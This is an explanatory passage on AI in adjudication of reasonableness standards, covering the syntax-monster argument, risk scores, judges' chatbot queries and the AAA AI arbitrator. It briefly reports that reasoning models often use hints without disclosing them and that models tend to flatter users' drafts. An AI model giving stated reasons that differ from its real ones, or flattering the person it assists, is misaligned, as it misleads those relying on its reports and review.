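The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a closed room. People pass him notes in Chinese, and he uses an English rulebook to work out which characters to send back. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) uses this story to explain the objection that a computer might write a sound legal opinion without grasping what it means. It also describes the legal scholar Joshua Davis's view that moral judgement requires a first-person point of view, from which somebody accepts reasons as her own.

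A judge knows why the warning sign was useless to the blind customer who slipped beside it, but a system might write "she could not see the sign" only because similar sentences often appear in opinions about blind claimants.

How serious this objection is depends on what understanding involves. In a practical sense, someone who understands why the sign was useless can apply that reason to new situations. They would realise that a recorded warning might have helped the customer, and that the sign would have mattered if her husband had read it to her. Testers can check for this ability, and a system that decides unfamiliar cases as good judges do must have a good deal of it.

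If understanding requires conscious experience, no set of correct answers can prove that a system understands. But it is hard to say what the customer would lose if the judge's reasons were sound and the judge felt nothing. Avery mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that human consciousness may itself be a kind of illusion, and answers that people at least treat reasons as their own and accept blame for what they decide. That is a good point about responsibility, but a person can understand negligence and still refuse to take the blame for anything.

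### The syntax monster

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi gives an argument meant to hold even if machines fully understood what they wrote. He imagines a universe in which statistical patterns in existing texts determine everything people will write. A creature called the syntax monster studies these patterns and can predict any judge's opinion word for word, so people make it a judge.

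The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and its opinion contains the usual legal reasons. But if Tom asks why it ruled against him, the true answer is that certain characters tend to follow certain others in legal documents. This explains the ruling but doesn't justify it, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away without paying.

The same monster could replace an economist who forecasts the stock market, because her forecasts rest on correlations anyway. But we expect judges at least to decide on grounds that could justify the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that all AI of the present kind relies on correlations, so no improvement in accuracy will enable it to meet this expectation. He thinks people are speaking loosely when they say that such a system decides a case, because it only predicts which outcome people will regard as correct.

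Volokh would say that the sound reasons in the monster's opinion are enough. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that somebody could find sound reasons for a decision that a judge had based on the position of the planets. He adds that in many cases the law allows more than one result. The court's choice is then right partly because the court followed an acceptable procedure, which includes deciding on the basis of reasons. If either side could properly have won the case about the oil, the fact that somebody can write a good opinion against the store is not enough to show that the decision was right.

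This argument is strong against a program that picks whichever result is easiest to defend, but weaker against all trained systems. Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that the monster uses only correlations, whereas a real system may have learned from correlations to compare the trouble of mopping a floor with the danger of a fall. A judge's brain can also make that comparison, even though its cells only pass signals to each other.

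Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the analogy with the brain because, he says, human reasoning cannot be reduced to brain processes, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to the electronic processes in its circuits. But if we can describe a person's reasoning without mentioning brain cells, it is not obvious why we could never describe a computer's reasoning without mentioning circuits.

### Stated reasons and real ones

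Whether a system's stated reasons are its real ones is partly a factual question. In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner, who ran the mock appeals with Saran, put the possible mismatch first among three obstacles to AI judges. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he said models produce plausible legal arguments, but those arguments may not be what led to their decisions. The finding that reasoning models often rely on a hint without mentioning it supports him.

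Testers can look for this gap. Suppose a system's output gives the customer's blindness as the only reason the store is liable. The testers change the file so that she has normal sight and change nothing else. If the store still loses, now for some other reason, her blindness was probably not the real ground. They could repeat this with many reasons and files to measure how often the stated reasons make a difference. Better systems could score higher, though Ebrahimi Afrouzi would presumably reply that even a perfect score shows only a more complicated correlation.

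Volokh points out that human judges, too, often cannot tell why they believed a witness or exercised a discretion one way rather than the other, and that they compose a persuasive explanation afterwards. In the war crimes appeal, the judges' votes depended on the general's character, but none of them wrote about it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges had no reasons for their decisions, this would discredit human courts without making machines any better. He also thinks that people can consciously decide on the basis of reasons, even if they sometimes fail to.

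He finds juries harder to explain. A jury gives no reasons, and its members may have voted the same way on different grounds. He suggests that juries mainly settle facts, for which correlations are good enough, or that each juror has reasons even if the jury states none. He is not sure that either answer works, and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries. In cases about reasonable care, this is a large concession, because American juries decide whether defendants were careless, which requires a value judgement as well as findings of fact.

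Another of Posner's obstacles is the gap between how judges really decide cases and the "official story" that models learn from their opinions. A system that matched judges' actual decisions would have overcome this obstacle, but it might have done so by learning to favour remorseful generals, as the judges did, while writing only about precedent. Its developers may not want that, and they would have to decide whether a good judge decides as judges really do or as judges' opinions say they do.

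### A different question

A system may also change the question that a court is trying to answer. Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, argues this about risk scores in criminal sentencing. COMPAS, a common program, compares 137 facts about an offender with the records of earlier offenders and gives the judge a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Critics have mostly asked whether such scores are biased, but Pruss argues that even an unbiased score would change how courts think about punishment.

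She thinks that using risk scores brings a formalist view of law into the decision. Such a program always makes the same recommendation for the same inputs, as if the right sentence followed mechanically from the facts, and it cannot reinterpret the law when society changes.

The scores also favour one purpose of punishment. Some people think a sentence should match what the offender deserves, and others think it should prevent future crime. A score based partly on schooling and family background is a poor measure of what an offender deserves, so a court that relies on it moves towards prevention without anyone having argued for that change.

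Pruss's point about formalism applies less well to language models, because they can respond to new arguments. A judge can also be consistent without being a formalist, since she could weigh fairness in the same way every time. Pruss's point about purpose is more troubling. A system trained to match good judges predicts what a good judge would say, while the judge asks whether the store was careful. The answers agree as long as good judges are right. But if good judges have all been too lenient with stores, as courts would have been with tug owners if they had excused every owner without a radio, only someone who asks whether the store was careful can find that out. A developer could train a system to assess carelessness directly, but would then face the lack of an agreed ground truth again.

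Pruss accepts that the size of the effect on judges is an empirical question. A Wisconsin judge who had seen a defendant's high COMPAS score insisted that he would have given the same sentence without it. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a low score and set harsher bail conditions when the defendant was Black, so they were evidently not just following the scores.

### Who may judge

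Suppose a law student reads the file on the spilled oil and writes, word for word, the opinion that the judge later issues. She has applied the standard of reasonable care as well as the judge has. But she has not decided the case, and her essay does not make the store liable. A machine that matched good judges would also be applying the standard, but it would not be deciding cases until somebody gave it the authority to do so.

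Some objections to AI judges would apply even to a system that never made a mistake, because they rest on the fact that the system is not a citizen or a person who has to live under the law. Better engineering could improve its grasp of reasons and how closely its stated grounds match its real ones, but could not change that fact.

As Avery summarises their view, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, whoever passes judgement under the law should also be subject to it, so that judges could change places with the people they judge. A judge who finds a driver careless must meet the same standard when driving. A juror who finds against a store might later face a claim over her own icy steps. This gives both of them a reason to set the standard neither too high nor too low. It also gives the losing side some assurance that the judge or juror would accept the same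 treatment. A machine cannot change places with the people it judges in this way, because it cannot pay damages from its own money or go to prison.

Judges often cannot change places with the parties. A judge cannot become a trucking company, and the justices who decided whether states could execute 17-year-old offenders could not become 17 again. Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes a related point against the claim that judges must belong to the community they serve, noting that colonial judges did not belong to it but were able to judge. His example also supports the claim, because people under colonial rule could fairly complain that those judges, however able, had no right to judge them.

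A better reply is that the voters who adopt a machine would be subject to its rulings. Any of them might become a claimant or defendant, so they would have good reason to insist on a fair standard. But this reply works only if they can find out how the machine decides and replace it when they disagree.

### Being heard by a person

A related objection is that a hearing is a meeting between people. Avery attributes it to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who thinks due process requires one person to listen to another and respond in good faith. Avery gives the example of a woman who contests a small fine in court. A machine might process her statement and reach the correct result, but nobody would have listened to her or taken responsibility for the answer.

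Avery tested whether people care about this. Participants read about a court ruling on the use of a public park. In one version the court did all the work, in another it used AI for research, and in the last AI did the research and wrote the opinion, and the court only approved it. The text of the ruling was the same each time. When AI had written it, participants gave it less moral authority and thought it less likely to influence people's moral beliefs. Their ratings also fell, but by less, when AI had only done the research.

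Avery describes this evidence as limited, because the studies are few and the samples modest. The evidence also does not show that the participants were right to give lower ratings. If people had rated the same ruling lower after learning that a woman wrote it, we would call that prejudice. Someone who thinks the lower ratings are justified needs a further reason, such as Pasquale's point about responsibility.

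Attitudes may also change. Volokh cites polls in which approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978. But he accepts that if the public refuses to regard a kind of judge as legitimate, that may be reason enough not to use it, even if the refusal is irrational.

### The jury's part in the standard

American lawmakers give juries little guidance about reasonable care. In several states, the standard instructions tell jurors that the law does not say how the test applies and that they must decide. Sheppard argues that this policy makes more sense as a way for citizens to share in government than as a way only to secure particular results. He thinks the word "reasonable" also gives jurors just enough direction to discuss the case properly, because they need reasons that other people could accept and cannot just favour whoever they like best. Automation removes the jurors,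 so Sheppard counts the loss of their participation as a drawback that no design can avoid.

How much is lost depends on what happens in jury rooms. Sheppard reports the scholar Jason Solomon's objection that men and people with prestigious jobs take a larger part in the discussion than others. Research on punitive damages found that jurors took the task seriously but were often unable to do it. Sheppard also suggests that moral language may put jurors in a more principled frame of mind. He cites an experiment in which people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but many laboratories repeated it in 2018 and did not find the effect.

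Few disputes reach a jury. Volokh cites figures from a group of American states showing that at most 0.5% of civil filings led to a jury trial. In England, judges decide nearly all negligence claims without a jury, and nobody doubts that they are applying the standard of reasonable care. So applying the standard cannot require public participation, though participation may be a good reason to keep people involved. Volokh allows that those who value it might want to keep human juries, or at least let criminal defendants insist on a human jury.

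### Thinking about how to act

Standards also affect people who never go to court. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that a standard can guide people by making them think about their situation. A driver who has to keep to a reasonable speed must watch the road as well as the speedometer. Seana Shiffrin, whom Sheppard quotes, holds that standards make citizens deliberate about how they treat each other, which teaches them what the law is for.

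If a machine gave the correct ruling on request, people might stop thinking about what they owe others. A store manager who could ask her phone how long spilled oil may stay on the floor would no longer have to consider what she owes her customers. Avery cites an experiment in which people tended to defer to AI in morally difficult decisions and took less responsibility for them.

The effect could spread beyond the people who ask. Avery notes Waldron's view that law is full of essentially contested concepts, such as justice, whose meaning people work out by continuing to argue. If managers, customers and judges all stopped arguing about reasonable care, the system would have no new human judgements to match, and its answers might keep reflecting the views people held at that time.

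Volokh sees predictability as one of the attractions of AI judges, because people would have a clearer idea of what a court would find reasonable. The manager who follows her phone's advice may well prevent more falls than one who thinks hard and gets it wrong. Those who side with Waldron and Shiffrin have to show that the thinking is worth some extra accidents, or that it prevents accidents in the long run by helping people notice new dangers.

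Human rulings also settle disputes, and people go on criticising them. People could criticise a machine's rulings too if it published its reasons and the losing side could appeal to a human court. Posner doubts that this would be the same, because judges belong to a complicated institution in which they answer to higher courts, deal with other jurisdictions and respond to public pressure. When a case could go either way, he said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". The Virginia judge who tossed a real coin had to answer for it and lost his job. If a model had made an equally arbitrary choice, people would have had to decide whether to blame its developer, the court that adopted it or nobody.

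The objections about authority hardly apply to the store's cleaning robot, because the robot doesn't judge anyone and nobody needs a court's permission to take reasonable care. If the robot mops up the oil when a careful employee would have, the customer is as safe as the standard requires. If it doesn't, she can still ask a jury to decide whether the store was careless.

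## Where is AI already used on such questions, and under what rules?

Courts and arbitrators have begun using language models while these disputes continue. Surveys suggest that most American federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School, but few judges publish their prompts. In private arbitration, one organisation now offers a system that drafts the whole decision.

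### Judges who asked a chatbot

James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's backyard and later faced a negligence claim over an accident involving it. His insurer refused to defend him, arguing that the accident did not arise from "landscaping". On appeal in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether it covers installing a trampoline. He found the answers helpful, but the court decided the case on other grounds in 2024. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* quotes his limited proposal that models might supply "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and the usual canons of interpretation.

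Newsom returned to the subject a few months later in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), another Eleventh Circuit case. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robber who "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its ordinary meaning, ten times each. The thirty answers differed in length and examples, but he found a common core, the use of bodily force or some physical object. This supported his view that pointing a gun is not enough. The answers had no effect on Deleon's sentence, because the court's earlier decisions bound Newsom to uphold the increase.

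He had asked only what the phrase means, and the definitions leave it somewhat open whether this cashier was restrained. One of Claude's answers included blocking a person's path, which requires no contact. Two of the appeals courts that read the guideline broadly had relied partly on the fact that robbers had blocked a victim's way or the doors of a bank.

Newsom also came to see the small differences between answers as an advantage, since ordinary people would not all give the same definition either. But repeated runs of one model differ only by chance, so they are a poor substitute for asking different people.

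"Landscaping" and "physically restrained" are vague terms rather than evaluative ones. *Ross v. United States* (2025), in the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, came closer to a value judgement, because the city's animal cruelty law applies to anyone who "unnecessarily" fails to give an animal "proper" protection from the weather. A trial judge convicted Niya Ross for leaving her dog in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98-degree day, with the windows open a few inches. Two of the three appeal judges reversed the conviction because nobody had measured the temperature inside the car and an animal control officer thought the dog looked fine. They held that common knowledge could not make up for the missing evidence.

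In his dissent, Judge Deahl used ChatGPT to test his view of what was common knowledge. The majority responded with its own question.

| Who asked | Question | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent | Is it harmful to leave a dog in a car for 80 minutes at 98°F with the windows down a few inches? | Yes, very harmful |
| Dissent | Is it harmful to leave a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F? | It depends |
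| Majority | How much was a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid worth in 2012? | Probably $3,000 to $5,000 |
| Dissent | Was such a car worth more than $1,000, beyond a reasonable doubt? | Probably, but it depends on the car |
| Dissent | Does leaving the dog in the car make harm very likely, beyond a reasonable doubt? | Yes |

The German shepherd and the Dodge came from earlier appeals in which the court had found the evidence insufficient. Deahl thought ChatGPT's cautious answer about the shepherd matched the first ruling. The majority pointed out that ChatGPT's confident answer about the Dodge conflicted with the second, in which the court had held that a jury could not be sure such a car was worth even $1,000. Deahl then added the burden of proof to the question, and ChatGPT's new answer was consistent with that ruling.

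Neither side gave the answers much weight. Deahl called his experiment "color commentary" and said ChatGPT is definitely not a good proxy for common knowledge, since it can also supply facts most people don't know, such as that niobium is the forty-first element. The majority shared his doubts and mentioned its own query only in a footnote. Judge Howard, who agreed with the majority, wrote separately to say that neither colleague had delegated the decision to AI.

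The exchange illustrates how much the answer depends on who writes the question. Deahl's prompt left out the points that persuaded the majority, which were the officer's opinion that the dog looked fine and the possibility that the car was in shade. He also asked whether leaving the dog was harmful, whereas the court had to decide whether the evidence at trial could prove that it was. A model can be right about dogs in hot cars in general without helping to answer the court's question.

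### An arbitrator's draft and a human signature

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association trained the system on its own past construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to Akin's *International Arbitration*, and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

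The parties submit their claims and evidence, and each checks that the system has summarised its case correctly. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. A specially trained human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues it. Both parties must agree to use the system; otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

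The American Arbitration Association currently limits its AI arbitrator to construction cases without live witnesses or complex factual issues. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the system suits "complex or subjective cases". But construction disputes probably involve both rules and evaluative standards. Reading the contract can settle whether a payment fell due on the thirtieth, while deciding whether a builder laid tiles with reasonable skill requires a value judgement. If both sides accept the same photographs of the tiles, the case falls within the association's limits even though the only question left is whether the work shows reasonable skill.

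The human review is therefore very important, but the parties can't observe it. They see the summary of their submissions but never the draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rethought the case or only checked the citations. A finished draft is also hard to read with an open mind. The association could ease this worry by publishing how often its arbitrators reverse the outcome the system proposed. A very low figure could mean either that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators review them passively. To find out which, somebody would need to give arbitrators a few deliberately flawed drafts.

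Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026. The claimed time savings are therefore projections or results of early testing, and they differ. The association says cases finish 20–25% faster, while Akin reports that the association projects 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be 40–50% faster.

The American Arbitration Association has also announced a simulator that needs only one party. It gives that party a non-binding simulated decision, according to *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026). A builder could use it to forecast the outcome of a dispute and decide whether to settle. A poor simulation would cost him money, but he could still have a hearing.

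An arbitrator who delegates the decision to AI without the parties' agreement risks having the award annulled. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied on AI to write it. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that the ground for annulment was the arbitrator's failure to follow the procedure the parties chose, and that a mistake of law would not have been enough. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) takes the case to mean that AI may assist with a decision but must not drive it. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* reads it more narrowly and stresses that the court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI.

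On the narrower reading, much depends on consent, because two companies that knowingly choose a machine-drafted award have not lost the procedure they bargained for. Legislators may restrict such awards even when the parties consent. In the spring of 2026, California was considering a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI and was close to becoming the first state with such a ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

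### The rules for courts

The most detailed legislation is the EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024), which lists high-risk uses. The list covers systems meant to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law and "in applying the law to a concrete set of facts". It also covers systems that do similar work in alternative dispute resolution, so moving a dispute from a court to an arbitrator does not by itself avoid the Act. High-risk systems are allowed, but their suppliers and users must meet duties such as testing for accuracy, keeping records and arranging human oversight. The Act's preamble adds that a human must make the final decision.

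Whether a system falls into the category depends on its intended use. A program sold to courts for drafting judgments plainly does. A general chatbot that a judge chooses to use, as Newsom did, is harder to classify because its maker did not design it for judges. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and do not materially influence the outcome. A supplier of simulated opinion polls might claim that exemption, but a poll about what is reasonable could easily influence the outcome of a case about reasonableness.

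These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply in August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses.

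England and the United States rely mainly on guidance. The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance in December 2023. The 2025 version tells judges that they are personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name. It accepts AI for summarising text, provided the judge checks the summary, but does not recommend it for legal analysis. Interim guidance issued to the US federal courts in July 2025 warns judges not to delegate core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and lets individual courts set their own policies.

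American judges' existing ethical duties also apply when they use AI. Howard's opinion in the hot-car case lists several from the Model Code of Judicial Conduct. A judge who relies on a biased system may breach her duties of impartiality and fairness, and not knowing how the system works is a poor excuse, because she also has a duty of competence. His court names the judges on a panel only a week before the hearing, and he worries that a judge who uploads the briefs earlier, to a service that trains on users' input, might reveal that she is on the panel.

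In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, a lawsuit against a state judge. The plaintiff alleged that the judge had relied wholly on AI to rule on his case, without any human thought, and argued that such a ruling was not a judicial act. Judges are immune from civil liability for judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones, unless they clearly have no jurisdiction. In the decision, which Reason quotes, the court held that issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal judicial function, and that the plaintiff had cited no authority for treating the use of AI as a clear absence of jurisdiction.

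The court assumed for the sake of argument that the judge had used AI, and held that she would be immune anyway. It neither found that she had done so nor approved of the practice. The litigant can still appeal in the state courts, and the state can still discipline a judge, but he can't get damages from her. So if a judge does hand a decision about reasonable care to AI, the customer who loses has to persuade a higher court that the result or the procedure was wrong, and she may never learn that AI was used.

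### Four ways to divide the work

Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, sorts judges' possible use of AI into assisted, AI-led and automated judging. For evaluative standards, it helps to divide assisted judging further, because a judge may use AI to find out what other people think or to check her own reasoning.

| The machine's part | What the system must do well | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
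| Opinion poll | Match the public's answers, including how far people disagree | The judge who relied on it |
| Second reader | Find real faults in a judge's draft without flattering her or talking her out of a sound view | The judge who signs |
| First decision, with a right of appeal | Decide ordinary cases soundly and give reasons that a losing party can attack | The court system that adopted it, then the judge who hears the appeal |
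| Final decision | Do the same in unusual cases, with nobody to correct it | Unclear; perhaps the seller or whoever authorised it |

Asking a model what people think is the least demanding use, provided the judge treats the answer only as evidence of what is reasonable. She should publish the prompt, as Judges Newsom and Deahl did.

A model works best as a second reader if the judge writes down her own view first. In the grocery spill, she might have overlooked that the customer was blind, and a model that points this out helps her even if it could not have decided the case. But models readily agree with their users, so it may simply praise her draft. At the American Arbitration Association, the machine writes first and the arbitrator reviews its draft, so the system must already be good enough to decide the case, and any error the arbitrator misses goes into a binding award. The association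 says that the award is the arbitrator's and that he is responsible for correcting errors, but he may not be liable for damages if he misses one, because American courts generally give arbitrators an immunity much like a judge's.

A right of appeal protects people only if they use it. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 small claims and gets 100 wrong. If 20 of the people wronged appeal and the judge corrects 18 of those errors, 82 remain. Many of these will probably affect people without lawyers.

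A useful right of appeal from a machine would also have to let a person make the value judgement afresh, which would use up some of the savings. In Ross's case, the question on appeal was whether any rational fact-finder could have convicted her, and the court would normally leave a trial judge's findings alone unless they were plainly wrong. Courts defer in this way partly because the trial judge heard the witnesses. If they deferred to a machine too, its finding about what was reasonable would stand unless it was absurd, even if the appeal judge would have decided otherwise.

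AI that makes the final decision is already on sale. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) describe Arbitrus, a fully automated arbitrator from a company that two of them run. They say it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. Their evidence is a trial on 100 hypothetical disputes, in which they report no incomplete answers and two cited sources that did not support the point made. These checks cover the quality of the writing and research, so a decision could pass them all and still treat a careful builder much too harshly.

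The name "Judge.AI" in their title comes from an earlier thought experiment in Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*. A new country has a program called Judge.AI decide all its court cases, and any citizen can ask it whether an act is legal before doing it and get the same answer it would give afterwards. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, must welcome this because what they really want is predictability. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the program interprets words with perfect accuracy.

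Even a perfect reading of "take reasonable care" does not reveal how long oil may stay on a shop floor, though it is easy to assume that reading a speed limit correctly is enough to apply it. If a program answered "nine minutes" in every case, the store would know what to expect, but only because the program had made a rule that the legislators chose not to write.
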